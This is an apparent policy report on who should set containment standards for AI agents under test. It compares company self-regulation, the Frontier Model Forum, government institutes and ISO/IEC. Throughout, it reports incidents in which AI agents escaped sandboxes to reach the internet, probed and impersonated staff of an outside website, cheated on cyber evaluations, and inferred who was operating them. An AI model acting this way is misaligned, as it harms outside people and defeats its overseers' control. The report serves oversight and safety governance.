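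Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a breach damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits, and that a testing firm could lose its access to unreleased models. If these consequences are serious enough, a company will write strict rules out of self-interest, and the conflicts above matter less.

OpenAI's behaviour after July supports this. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then accepted a two-week pause and the cost of monitoring, though no regulator had ordered either. The response was expensive, but fear for its reputation was probably only part of the motive, given what the company was learning about Astra.

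The months before July are harder to explain on this view, because companies already faced the same potential losses. OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. One of its teams noticed unintended internet access in May, and Anthropic had already written about models leaving a sandbox. None of this led to anything like the October rule. The difference in July was that another company had announced a break-in, so companies seem to respond to this incentive mainly once outsiders know what has happened.

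Victims often don't know about a breach, and they can't sue over one they never learn of. Some of the victims here had noticed nothing, and The Record notes that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators.

The threat of losing access looks like the weakest of the three. Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and technology chief, told Globes in September that the firm had lost no clients, that its relationships with them had become stronger, and that they wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed. Nevo has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, customers may have judged that a supplier with a recent bad experience would be more careful than a new one. That reasoning is sensible, but it does little to deter other suppliers.

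Another private testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had trouble in October. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in which agents from the firm's testing probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. This was a test of alignment rather than cyber skills, and one firm is weak evidence about an industry. But agents from a private firm's test were still trying to exploit an outside organisation's website months after the summer's incidents became news.

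Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Self-interest could explain this, because a company can respond to public criticism by announcing that it has closed a connection, while better detection may mostly give it more incidents to report.

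### What the texts say about the example rule

The earlier rule was *no outbound internet access in cyber tests with safeguards off, unless a named person approves it.* The table shows the closest match in each text.

| Text | Days after 21 July | Nearest provision | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 4 August | 14 | A promise to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards | Tests by outsiders |
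| OpenAI, 18 August | 28 | More isolation from the internet for higher-risk work | OpenAI's research systems |
| Irregular, August | Under 42 | Controlled access is "at times critical"; standards to follow in the white paper | Irregular's tests |
| OpenAI, 28 September | 69 | Any senior reviewer can veto a run | Frontier training |
| OpenAI, 23 October | 94 | An offline environment | Internal training and evaluation |

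OpenAI's rule for its own training is now stricter than the example rule, because the ban as reported gives nobody the power to approve an exception. For tests by outsiders, the August promise implies that somebody at OpenAI decides on requests for internet access, but it doesn't specify who decides or whether requests are normally approved. Irregular agrees that the field urgently needs to discuss standards for internet access, but it hasn't yet proposed one. The clearest rule therefore covers machines that OpenAI runs itself, while the failures at AISI and Irregular happened on machines run by others.

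An outsider can't verify much of this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports two more commitments from an OpenAI overview of 18 November. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Both are precise enough to test, but only by someone with access to the systems. Everyone else would learn of a breach by finding an agent on their own website, as Epoch AI did.

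The September guidelines come closest to a solution. According to 卜, OpenAI is to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do and give auditors enough access to check a safety case. An auditor with those records could see whether a connection was open and who had approved it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI is also to publish its findings after a serious incident, though it would still decide which incidents are serious.

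## Can a consortium of AI companies set them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers involved in the failures at Irregular, had all joined the Frontier Model Forum by May 2024. The consortium's job includes identifying best practices and supporting standards for AI safety and security. By early September 2026 it had not published anything specifically on containing a model under test, and it appears not to have done so since.

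### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be "the first true A.I. lobby", though the Forum denies that it lobbies. According to its *Our mission*, members' fees fund the Forum and a board of members' representatives oversees it. If it set containment standards, its staff would therefore be writing rules for the companies that fund their salaries, and those companies would have to pay to comply with strict rules.

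The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the Forum's staff interview safety experts at member firms, hold workshops with them, and take in outside feedback where possible. This is a good way to find out what the leading companies already do, but it would have been a poor way to write a containment rule. According to AISI, common practice in the spring of 2026 included open internet access with the filters off, so a Forum paper written then could easily have recommended it.

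The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to September 2026. Three come closest to addressing containment: a May brief on incident reporting, a June brief on security practices for AI agents, and *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), on how members arrange outside testing. The June brief came out eight days after OpenAI's agents first gained unintended access to the internet.

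In November the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that the scale resembles the scoring system security teams use for software flaws, and that it rates jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The US agencies still want a severity score for incidents in which an agent escapes control, and the Forum could probably write one.

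### What became of OpenAI's promise

In its 4 August post, OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices for high-risk evaluations. Four months later, there was no public sign of a joint text on containment or of who had met to discuss one.

OpenAI seems to have moved on to a larger project. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would develop voluntary standards with other labs, "with or without government support". Lehane named monitoring as the most urgent place to start. The piece mentions isolation only as something OpenAI has already strengthened on its own systems.

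Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays press reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Containment would fit under testing, though the reports don't mention it.

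OpenAI would presumably have invited AISI, among other institutes. On 12 October, ten weeks after the promise, AISI offered its expertise to "an industry-wide effort" and described shared best practice as still to be established.

The companies already have places to meet. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards groups that the company helped found or takes part in. The companies can also agree quickly on some things. More than a hundred firms, including Hugging Face, the victim of July's breach, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* in August. But an open letter isn't binding, and a containment rule would require its signatories to change how they run tests.

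### What a consortium could add

The best argument for a consortium is that containment failures are so rare that a single company may see too few to find a pattern. At the rate Anthropic first reported, a developer with a tenth as many runs as Anthropic would expect to find fewer than one failure. By pooling their records, companies could see which faults recur and which controls caught them.

Pooling reports wouldn't by itself have exposed the open connection at Irregular, because for months nobody had noticed anything to report. But a team at OpenAI saw unintended internet access in May, and if it had warned the other consortium members then, Anthropic might have searched its records two months earlier.

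The Forum already had a channel for such warnings, an agreement announced in March 2025 under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Google was a member but didn't tell other developers about its own breach until September 2026. Either the agreement didn't cover accidents in testing or Google didn't think it did. In both cases, a containment standard would need a firmer duty to report.

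A consortium could also agree on one set of terms for the testing firms its members share. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments, so developers keep using the same ones. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. A testing firm with four customers could face four such lists. One shared requirement, that the supplier prove before each run that the forbidden connection fails, would be simpler to follow and harder for a customer in a hurry to waive.

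A shared rule would also reduce the temptation to save money on safety. A rival that had the same hardware as OpenAI but did no monitoring would have up to a fifth more computing power left for research. If both companies monitor, neither has this advantage. But each has to believe that the other is monitoring, and none of the Forum's three mandates (best practices, research and information sharing) includes inspection.

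### Why agreement may be weak or exclusive

Companies that have to agree on a standard tend to settle on what the least willing of them will accept. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and also lobbied for the industry. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the institute's standards had sunk towards a level almost every operator could easily meet.

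Google might have been the member least willing to require notification, since it later defended its silence by pointing to how its model had behaved. If the members had drafted a reporting rule in August, Google would have had a good reason to ask for an exception for models that stop on their own, and the others might have agreed to get Google to sign.

Newcomers complain instead about who gets to write the rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires evidence that a firm can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Neither Irregular, a testing firm, nor AISI would qualify on that basis, although both would have to work under the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that his complaint is about who writes the guardrails and who gets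 to take part, not about guardrails themselves.

Competition law partly supports that complaint. US antitrust law lets competitors write technical standards together, but courts look at the effect on rivals and how the group reached its decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld damages against a maker of steel electrical conduit that, with its allies, had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. A good motive isn't a complete defence. In 1978 the same court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous.

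A containment rule would probably be safe under antitrust law, since a requirement to test whether a machine is online has little to do with prices or output. Agreeing to delay releases until containment improves, or to stop using a particular testing firm, would be much riskier. These are the strongest penalties a consortium could apply, so it has more legal freedom to write a rule than to enforce one. Congress has reduced the possible damages for standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but a consortium of large developers would have trouble qualifying.

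None of the six members the Forum has announced is a Chinese developer. A Chinese company a few months behind the leaders could still meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model, which requires only that the model outperform everything that has been widely available for at least a year. The greater obstacle is probably political, because a useful exchange of incident data would show a foreign competitor where American test systems are weak.

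Their absence matters less for tests that American suppliers run, because a supplier that has changed its test environment for OpenAI will probably use the new version for other models too. It matters more for models that anyone can download, because no developer can set the conditions for testing them. Lehane expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

### The nuclear utilities' institute

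American electricity companies faced a similar problem after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had written a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

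The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It collects reports of faults from every plant and sends out the lessons. It also inspects each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks watching people work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO does not make the grades public, but at a closed annual meeting its president shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO, found that embarrassment in front of peers was one of INPO's main sources of influence. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere.

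The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so leaving INPO isn't a realistic option.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. Peer pressure alone wasn't enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and within about a year of the shutdown both of the company's top executives had left.

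Safety improved. INPO's president told the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that the usual figure was now zero. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO's inspectors also missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, as did the NRC's. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

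The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, began without outside inspection or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members cut their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable firms outside it. The Forum currently looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO.

### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI companies?

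AI companies have the advantage of being few. INPO began with dozens of utilities, while a handful of developers account for the failures of 2026. A private ranking of their test environments would probably embarrass whichever developer came last.

AI companies have a weaker sense of shared fate than utilities did in 1979. OpenAI's breach did affect its rivals, because it prompted Anthropic's search and increased public pressure on all of them. But utilities mostly had local monopolies, so one company's accident brought the others no customers, whereas an AI developer can gain business from a competitor's embarrassment.

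Competition doesn't always make an industry less safe. The economist Catherine Hausman showed in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that nuclear plants sold to owners in competitive markets became no less safe, and by some measures safer. Those owners had a reason to keep their reactors safe, because unsafe reactors often have to shut down and earn nothing while they are off. AI developers don't have the same daily incentive to fix a leaky sandbox, because it still produces test results.

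Peer inspection would also be harder, because an engineer from Google inside OpenAI's research cluster might learn a great deal that helps Google, whereas a visiting reactor operator learns little that helps a rival utility. Independent inspectors would avoid this problem, and Anthropic has already let METR investigate its incidents. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, calls for such evaluators not to be owned or governed by AI companies, and to be open about their methods and findings. INPO's confidential grades would not meet the openness condition. A standards body controlled by the developers would put evaluators' independence at risk if it also decided which auditors to certify.

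No comparable mutual insurer appears to exist for AI developers, and no US agency licenses test environments. The lack of a licensing agency matters for the planned Standards Authority, which is modeled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal commission approves its rules. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies are now going ahead without it, and nobody has said what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

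Developers have power over their suppliers because they control access to unreleased models, much as payment card companies have power over the shops that accept their cards. The Forum could publish a one-page clause requiring proof that the sandbox is offline, and each member could decide separately whether to put it in its contracts, which should keep the competition-law risk fairly low. The clause would have caught the fault at Irregular, but not the one at OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the test itself.

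## Can national AI institutes and cyber security agencies set them?

Between early October and mid-November 2026, government bodies in Britain, the United States and Australia published material on containing AI models during tests. None of it is binding. These bodies don't sell models or testing services, so they avoid some of the conflicts of interest that companies have. But they see unreleased models only when developers choose to share them, and AISI ran one of the tests that failed.

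### AISI's repairs

On 1 October, 65 days after discovering that its agents had acted against real people, AISI reported that it had finished a first phase of repairs. The biggest change is that agents in its cyber tests no longer get internet access. This is stricter than the rule AISI announced in August, which required an active justification for such access.

AISI also blocks connections at two layers, so a mistake in one shouldn't be enough to put an agent online. A second layer would probably have prevented the breaches in Irregular's environments.

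Blocking can still fail, so AISI now monitors its tests live, which it wasn't doing in July. It also makes checks before each run. AISI had promised in its incident report to confirm that every task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

The work was unfinished on 1 October, and AISI could not yet resume all of its evaluations. The incident report also committed AISI to an audit of past tests, in case similar behaviour had gone unnoticed, and to an independent review by METR. In August, AISI and METR were still discussing the review's scope.

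AISI warns that controls like these burden small evaluators most. Its repairs took several teams about nine weeks, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. A small testing firm can't normally call on a national agency for help. If a standard copied AISI's setup, some small evaluators might stop running dangerous cyber tests, which would leave more of that testing to the developers.

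A government institute can lower the cost by giving its tools away. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this with Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In June it also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect, with links to code. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes one of the guide's five parts as "matching containment to the risk of the work". If AISI released its new network controls in the same way, a small firm could install them instead of designing its own. But AISI's agents went beyond their permitted limits five weeks after the Playbook came out, so publishing a good guide evidently doesn't ensure that its author follows it.

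### Best practice now, formal standards later

On 22 September the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. On 12 October AISI published its paper on technical best practice, which sets out the controls it considers most urgent and how it hopes to develop them with companies.

AISI argues that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. OpenAI's case supports this, because its agents first got online during training. A standard limited to formal pre-release evaluations would not have covered that. But AISI doesn't train frontier models, so it would need developers to explain how a training cluster differs from a test range.

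AISI's stated aim is to help establish voluntary practices that might later contribute to formal standards. It does not aim to mandate requirements, which it could not do without legislation.

Beginning with best practice rather than a formal standard makes technical sense, because a standard written in the summer might have required hardened virtual machines, which OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of this autumn. But best practice has to mean more than common practice, which until July included open internet access with the filters off. AISI is better placed than the Frontier Model Forum to judge which practices are best, because it can attack a proposed control before recommending it.

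### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, 114 days after OpenAI's disclosure. ASD wrote it mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise cyber tests of AI models and manage the risks. Their organisations may be assessing a model's hacking ability or preparing to use it in their own cyber defences, so the audience includes banks trying out an AI security agent as well as frontier developers.

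ASD asks these leaders to start with threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also asks them to fix weaknesses and apply lessons from past incidents to later tests. The guidance covers the whole "testing harness", ASD's term for the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting systems around an agent. That definition seems to include a supplier's package server or logging service, which is helpful given how OpenAI's agents got out.

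ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic and AISI had both relied on prompts in the tests that went wrong.

It makes sense to address managers, because AISI's failure began with a decision about acceptable risk, and no engineer could have fixed it by correcting a setting. But there are many ways to follow advice to model threats and limit permissions, and some are weak. An organisation with an air gap and one with an open connection could both truthfully say they had followed it.

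ASD often issues advice jointly with American and British agencies, but its summary of this publication lists no co-signers. None of the developers and testing firms involved in the summer's failures is Australian, so a joint text would have had more influence on them.

### CAISI and the American testing framework

CAISI, the centre inside NIST, tests models and writes guidance. In July, it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which found that the Chinese model was behind the leading closed American models. CAISI's main containment guidance so far is its contribution to October's ten practices, which are the most detailed containment advice from any government.

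The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its third and current name replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", following a wider change of vocabulary. In *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, Leong (2026) reports that the president ordered the change in late September and brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). For a containment standard, the name matters less than whether the centre keeps its testers and stays inside NIST.

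The White House has a separate, voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. An executive order of 2 June called for the framework, and officials finished it by the deadline, around the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The president ordered this framework seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its breach, so it did not begin as a response to agents escaping. It deals with what a model can do, whereas a containment standard is meant to protect people outside the test while those abilities are being measured. A government that invites more hacking tests also creates more chances for containment to fail, so it would be sensible to make proof of containment a condition of taking part.

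The framework also shows that government can work quickly. Officials finished it in about two months, less time than OpenAI took to announce an end to live internet access in training. But they had a presidential deadline, and nobody has set one for containment standards.

### The international network

A developer in California may use a supplier in Israel and give early access to an institute in London, so national rules could easily conflict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be a natural place to resolve such conflicts. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US; China is not a member. AISI coordinates the network, according to digit.fyi.

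The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests in which software grades a model's answers, such as multiple-choice questions. It does not deal with containment, and it explicitly excludes tests of agents. For sandbox configuration, it refers readers to other texts, including a NIST draft and a protocol by METR. It lists sandbox configuration among "methodological considerations", next to the reliability of agents, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more about valid results than about harm to outsiders.

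The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul where members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The institute published it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before its own incident began.

The scope is defensible for a first document, because the network wrote it for new third-party evaluators, who will probably start with simple tests. But the document also explains how to get the most out of a model, for instance by adjusting prompts so that it refuses less often. An evaluator who moves on to testing agents will have learned how to reduce refusals but will need other guidance on containment. The network says it may cover agents in future publications. Its members have relevant experience from a joint exercise in 2025 that tested agents on cybersecurity,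 among other things.

### Where each body stands on the example rule

The example rule was *no outbound internet access in cyber tests with safeguards off, unless a named person approves it.*

| Body | Position on outbound access | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | None in cyber tests of agents | AISI's own tests |
| CAISI, with NSA and CISA | A strict allowlist "where possible", with traffic through a monitored gateway | Any organisation that chooses to follow it |
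| ASD | Work out beforehand how an agent could misuse network access, and limit its permissions | Any organisation running higher-risk cyber tests of AI |
| International network | None; tests of agents are out of scope | Third-party evaluators |

The White House framework is about measuring abilities, so it has no obvious counterpart to the rule. AISI is the only body in the table with a rule as definite as the example, and it applies that rule only to itself. The American advice covers many more organisations but allows exceptions without specifying who grants them. ASD comes closest to the "named person", because it addresses the leaders who authorise tests, but a reader would still have to turn its advice into a rule.

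These positions could fit together. AISI's ban could be the default, the American allowlist could be the approved exception, and one of ASD's senior leaders could sign for that exception. No government body has yet combined the three in one text.

### What government bodies bring

An agency loses no sales when a test takes longer, and it can write guidance for people who have no contract with a developer. Such guidance will matter more as models that anyone can download improve. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes an estimate that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone with enough hardware may therefore be able to run much the same dangerous tests within about half a year of a frontier release, and they could at least read public guidance on how to contain them.

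Security clearances are another advantage. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. For containment, that might include knowledge of how skilled attackers get out of isolated systems. An agency might also persuade companies to share incident details that they would never publish.

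But a testing firm can't judge whether an expensive control is worth having if the reason for it is classified. The NSA, ASD and the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, also break into foreign systems, so any of them might know of a flaw in common sandbox software and prefer to keep it secret for its own use. Britain and the United States both have formal procedures for deciding when to disclose such flaws, but outsiders rarely see the decisions. These problems are one reason to have a civilian body such as CAISI or AISI lead the drafting, with the intelligence agencies advising.

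AISI also has a lot of practical experience. In March 2026 it introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In early July AISI used frontier models to search the same platform for misconfigurations. Few organisations other than the developers have done anything comparable. The July search couldn't have prevented the incident later that month, however, because it looked for mistakes and the open connection was deliberate.

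In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, says that shared technical standards will probably be necessary, but thinks companies publish too little for anyone to write them yet. The companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Companies also find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange details in private, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public reports.

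Cotra is writing about the whole risk of losing control of AI, which is much broader than containment. A standard can require a check on whether a machine is online without any new science. The objection is stronger for monitoring, because whoever drafts the standard would need to know how often each method misses a real breach. A government body could help by collecting these figures from several developers and publishing the pattern without identifying anyone, though it would still depend on the developers' willingness to share them.

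### Access by permission

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. This mattered in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, when the administration reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

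Seventeen days is short, and AISI was soon testing the newest models again. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI has built. This result shows why access matters to anyone writing containment rules, since models that beat a new test range that quickly may also break out of a recommended sandbox. Without access, AISI would have to test its boundaries on open models, which are several months behind. Those tests could catch ordinary mistakes, but they couldn't certify that a boundary will hold against the newest models.

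Dependence on developers could also make an institute too lenient, more probably about developers' internal tests than about its own tests or Irregular's. Developers have good reason to want outside testers to contain their models well, so AISI risks little by being strict with testers. A strict rule for developers' own clusters would cost developers money and take up their time, and AISI would be imposing it on companies whose goodwill it needs. OpenAI's breach began in such a cluster. No evidence shows that AISI has softened a text for this reason.

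CAISI is in a somewhat stronger position, since American companies have more reason to keep their own government happy. But it is closer to the politics. In late September the administration was still promoting self-regulation. On 9 October, as The Straits Times reports, the administration's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, and within days the request about AISI was gone. A developer trying to plan a new test environment around federal policy that autumn would have found it confusing.

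Technical guidance can survive this sort of political turbulence if it stays uncontroversial, as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has under several administrations. Politicians have little reason to fight over guidance on network layers and approval logs, but a rule that could delay an American model's release would attract much more attention.

Staffing is a less obvious constraint. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower pay than in the private sector, but warn against overstretching those people. AISI's recent work also covers subjects including biological models, AI persuasion and children's safety. The engineers who could maintain a containment standard are presumably the ones who spent August and September repairing AISI's own systems. Revising guidance every few months would leave them less time for testing.

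### AISI as author and operator

AISI runs tests itself, so there is a risk that it would write rules that allow what it has already done. So far it has not, since the ban it adopted in October would have ruled out its July test.

AISI's expertise did not prevent its own incident in July. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It had good evidence that agents look for unintended ways to finish a task, but had not reconsidered its decision to allow internet access. A standard written by the same experts would therefore need a fixed date or trigger for reviewing such decisions.

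AISI writes frankly about this in its account of the incident, but it also describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" that found the problem through its own procedures. Any organisation might write that about itself, so someone else should investigate. The United States handles a similar overlap in aviation by giving investigations to a separate agency. The Federal Aviation Administration writes safety rules and also runs air traffic control, while the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made independent in 1974, investigates accidents, including those in which controllers were at fault.

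METR's planned review would give AISI something like this. METR is outside government and has experience of such investigations. But it builds its own evaluations on Inspect and contributes code to it, so it both knows AISI's software well and has a stake in it. That is probably an acceptable trade-off for a review of one incident. If AISI's practice became the basis of a standard for everyone, the government would do better to appoint a reviewer who doesn't use AISI's tools.

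## Can formal standards organisations set them?

Formal standards organisations neither sell nor test AI models, so unlike AISI, they would not be writing rules for themselves. The two most relevant are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI. But their staff mostly run the procedure, while people from companies, governments and universities write the text, and many of those people have a stake in what it says.

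### How ISO and IEC make a standard

If the UK wanted an international standard on containing AI models during tests, BSI, the British standards body, would send the AI committee a proposal, preferably with a first draft. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), member countries then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the period. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least five countries promise to supply experts.

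A working group of experts drafts the standard until it reaches consensus. Member countries usually comment on the draft. They then vote on a revised version, called the enquiry draft, and sometimes on a final one. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body, lists up to 36 months for the default path and about nine months for the shortest. The shortest path suits only a group that starts with a nearly finished draft, because two votes and a translation take up at least 28 of its 39 weeks.

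ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. If BSI had submitted its proposal on the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, the standard could not have come out before April 2027. A slow project could easily run until the second half of 2029.

The best-known AI standard so far is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and checks its own work. Public comments on the enquiry draft closed on 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards. Although the draft was already complete enough to show the public, ISO/IEC (2023) took another 50 weeks to publish the standard, on 18 December.

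Revision is the harder problem. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, and a committee can start a revision sooner without the first 12-week vote, but the new text still has to go through the enquiry. AISI's decision to allow open internet access went out of date much faster than that. A formal standard on containment should therefore contain only requirements that will still make sense several models later. A requirement to show that the forbidden connection fails before each run would probably qualify, but a requirement to use a hardened virtual machine would already be out of date.

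### Who writes the text and who pays

National bodies appoint the experts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. The ISO/IEC definition of a standard's total cost includes travel and the value of experts' time. Remote meetings reduce travel costs, but someone still has to pay for the hours. A large company can afford to keep an engineer on a committee for three years, while a small testing firm or a charity would struggle to do so.

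Companies can't join an ISO committee in their own name. Non-profit organisations can apply to become liaisons, which may comment and send people to working groups but have no vote. The Frontier Model Forum might qualify, but METR, a non-profit evaluator, probably wouldn't, because ISO and IEC expect liaisons to be multinational organisations with members. An engineer from METR would have to persuade the American standards body to appoint them, or attend at most two meetings as a guest.

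Every participating country has one vote, so Norway's counts as much as the United States'. Small countries can therefore help block a text, but they have less influence over its content because a country with one expert can't follow every draft. China also takes part, although it belongs to neither the Forum nor the international network of AI institutes. A standard that China had helped write would have a better chance of reaching Chinese testers. But American developers might then withhold the most helpful details, such as how their own agents escaped containment.

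Voting by country doesn't always keep one company from dominating. In 2007, ISO and IEC members voted on a document format that Microsoft had developed. More than 20 firms, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it decided, and a Microsoft employee had offered some partners marketing support for taking part. Sweden's standards body annulled the committee's result because one participant had voted more than once. The format failed the international vote that year but passed in 2008. Less money depends on a sandbox rule than on an office document format, but a developer with offices in many countries could still put staff on several national committees.

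The requirement for experts from five countries could also be hard to meet, since few countries have people who have built or attacked a test environment for frontier models. ISO and IEC can waive the minimum when the knowledge exists in very few places, but they can't do much about employers who don't want to lend out their engineers for years.

### The European delay

The European Union has already tried relying on formal standards in its AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies.

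In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how such standards get their legal force. The Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Companies may choose another method, but they must show that it meets the law. Most prefer the standard because arguing with a regulator over an unfamiliar method is expensive, so a voluntary standard becomes close to compulsory in practice.

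The Commission first requested the AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced a new target of late 2026 and "exceptional" measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The first standard to be adopted was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) records that the public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, more than three years after the Commission's first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which seems overstated for a quality management standard.

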